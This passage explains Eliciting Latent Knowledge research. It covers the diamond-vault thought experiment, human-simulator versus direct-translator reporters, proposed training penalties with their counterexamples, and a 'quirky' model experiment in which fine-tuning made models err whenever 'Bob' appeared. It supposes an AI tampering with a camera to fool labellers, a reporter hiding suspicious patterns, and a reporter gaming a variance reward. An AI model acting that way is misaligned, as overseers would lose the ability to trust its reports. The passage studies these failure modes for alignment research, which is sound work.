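If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters fit them perfectly. If the data also include hidden thefts, labelled as people would label them, the human simulator fits better. With 100 such thefts among 10,000 cases, it matches every label while the direct translator matches 99%, so the wrong reporter would score higher on held-out labels. A network that reproduces JET's artifacts has the same advantage when it is scored against other JET reconstructions.

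Training can favour the direct translator only on examples where the labeller would be wrong and someone else knows the truth. One proposal is to have a person secretly operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 7, 12 and 90 would miss it. But a reporter could also fit these labels by simulating a more careful person who checks all 100. That reporter would still fail when the AI exploits a weakness that no person understands.

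AI assistants could help people understand more of these cases. But Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict the video might take much less computation than training assistants to explain everything the network has learned. The predictor could then still detect thefts that the assisted labellers miss.

Other proposals add a penalty to training so that it favours the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels. Each has a counterexample:

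| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor represents the room atom by atom, translation could be even more complex |
| Penalize computation | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may still take less computation than translating a very large model |
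| Penalize the use of late stages of the prediction | The theft happens before the final video | Once the camera is tampered with, the person's answer may be settled before the theft itself |

Another proposal is to check the reporter's answers for contradictions. Suppose an action gives a 49% chance of camera tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The diamond then appears safe about half the time. A person who does not understand the action might consider both explanations equally likely. A human simulator would report tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both. This pattern would be suspicious because the two events are independent. However, a reporter could learn to hide the pattern, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that hiding it could still be easier than translating.

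The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could get this reward by using details of the predictor's state as random numbers to choose between answers a person would find plausible.

These counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case. They also suggest practical ways to reduce the advantage that wrong labels give the simulator: penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, training another model to point out possible labelling mistakes, and rechecking labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter.

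Experiments so far give some reason for hope, because models can retain correct information even when their answers are wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Linear classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer. But the researchers could check the classifiers' results because they had chosen the errors and knew the truth, whereas nobody could check results about hidden thefts.
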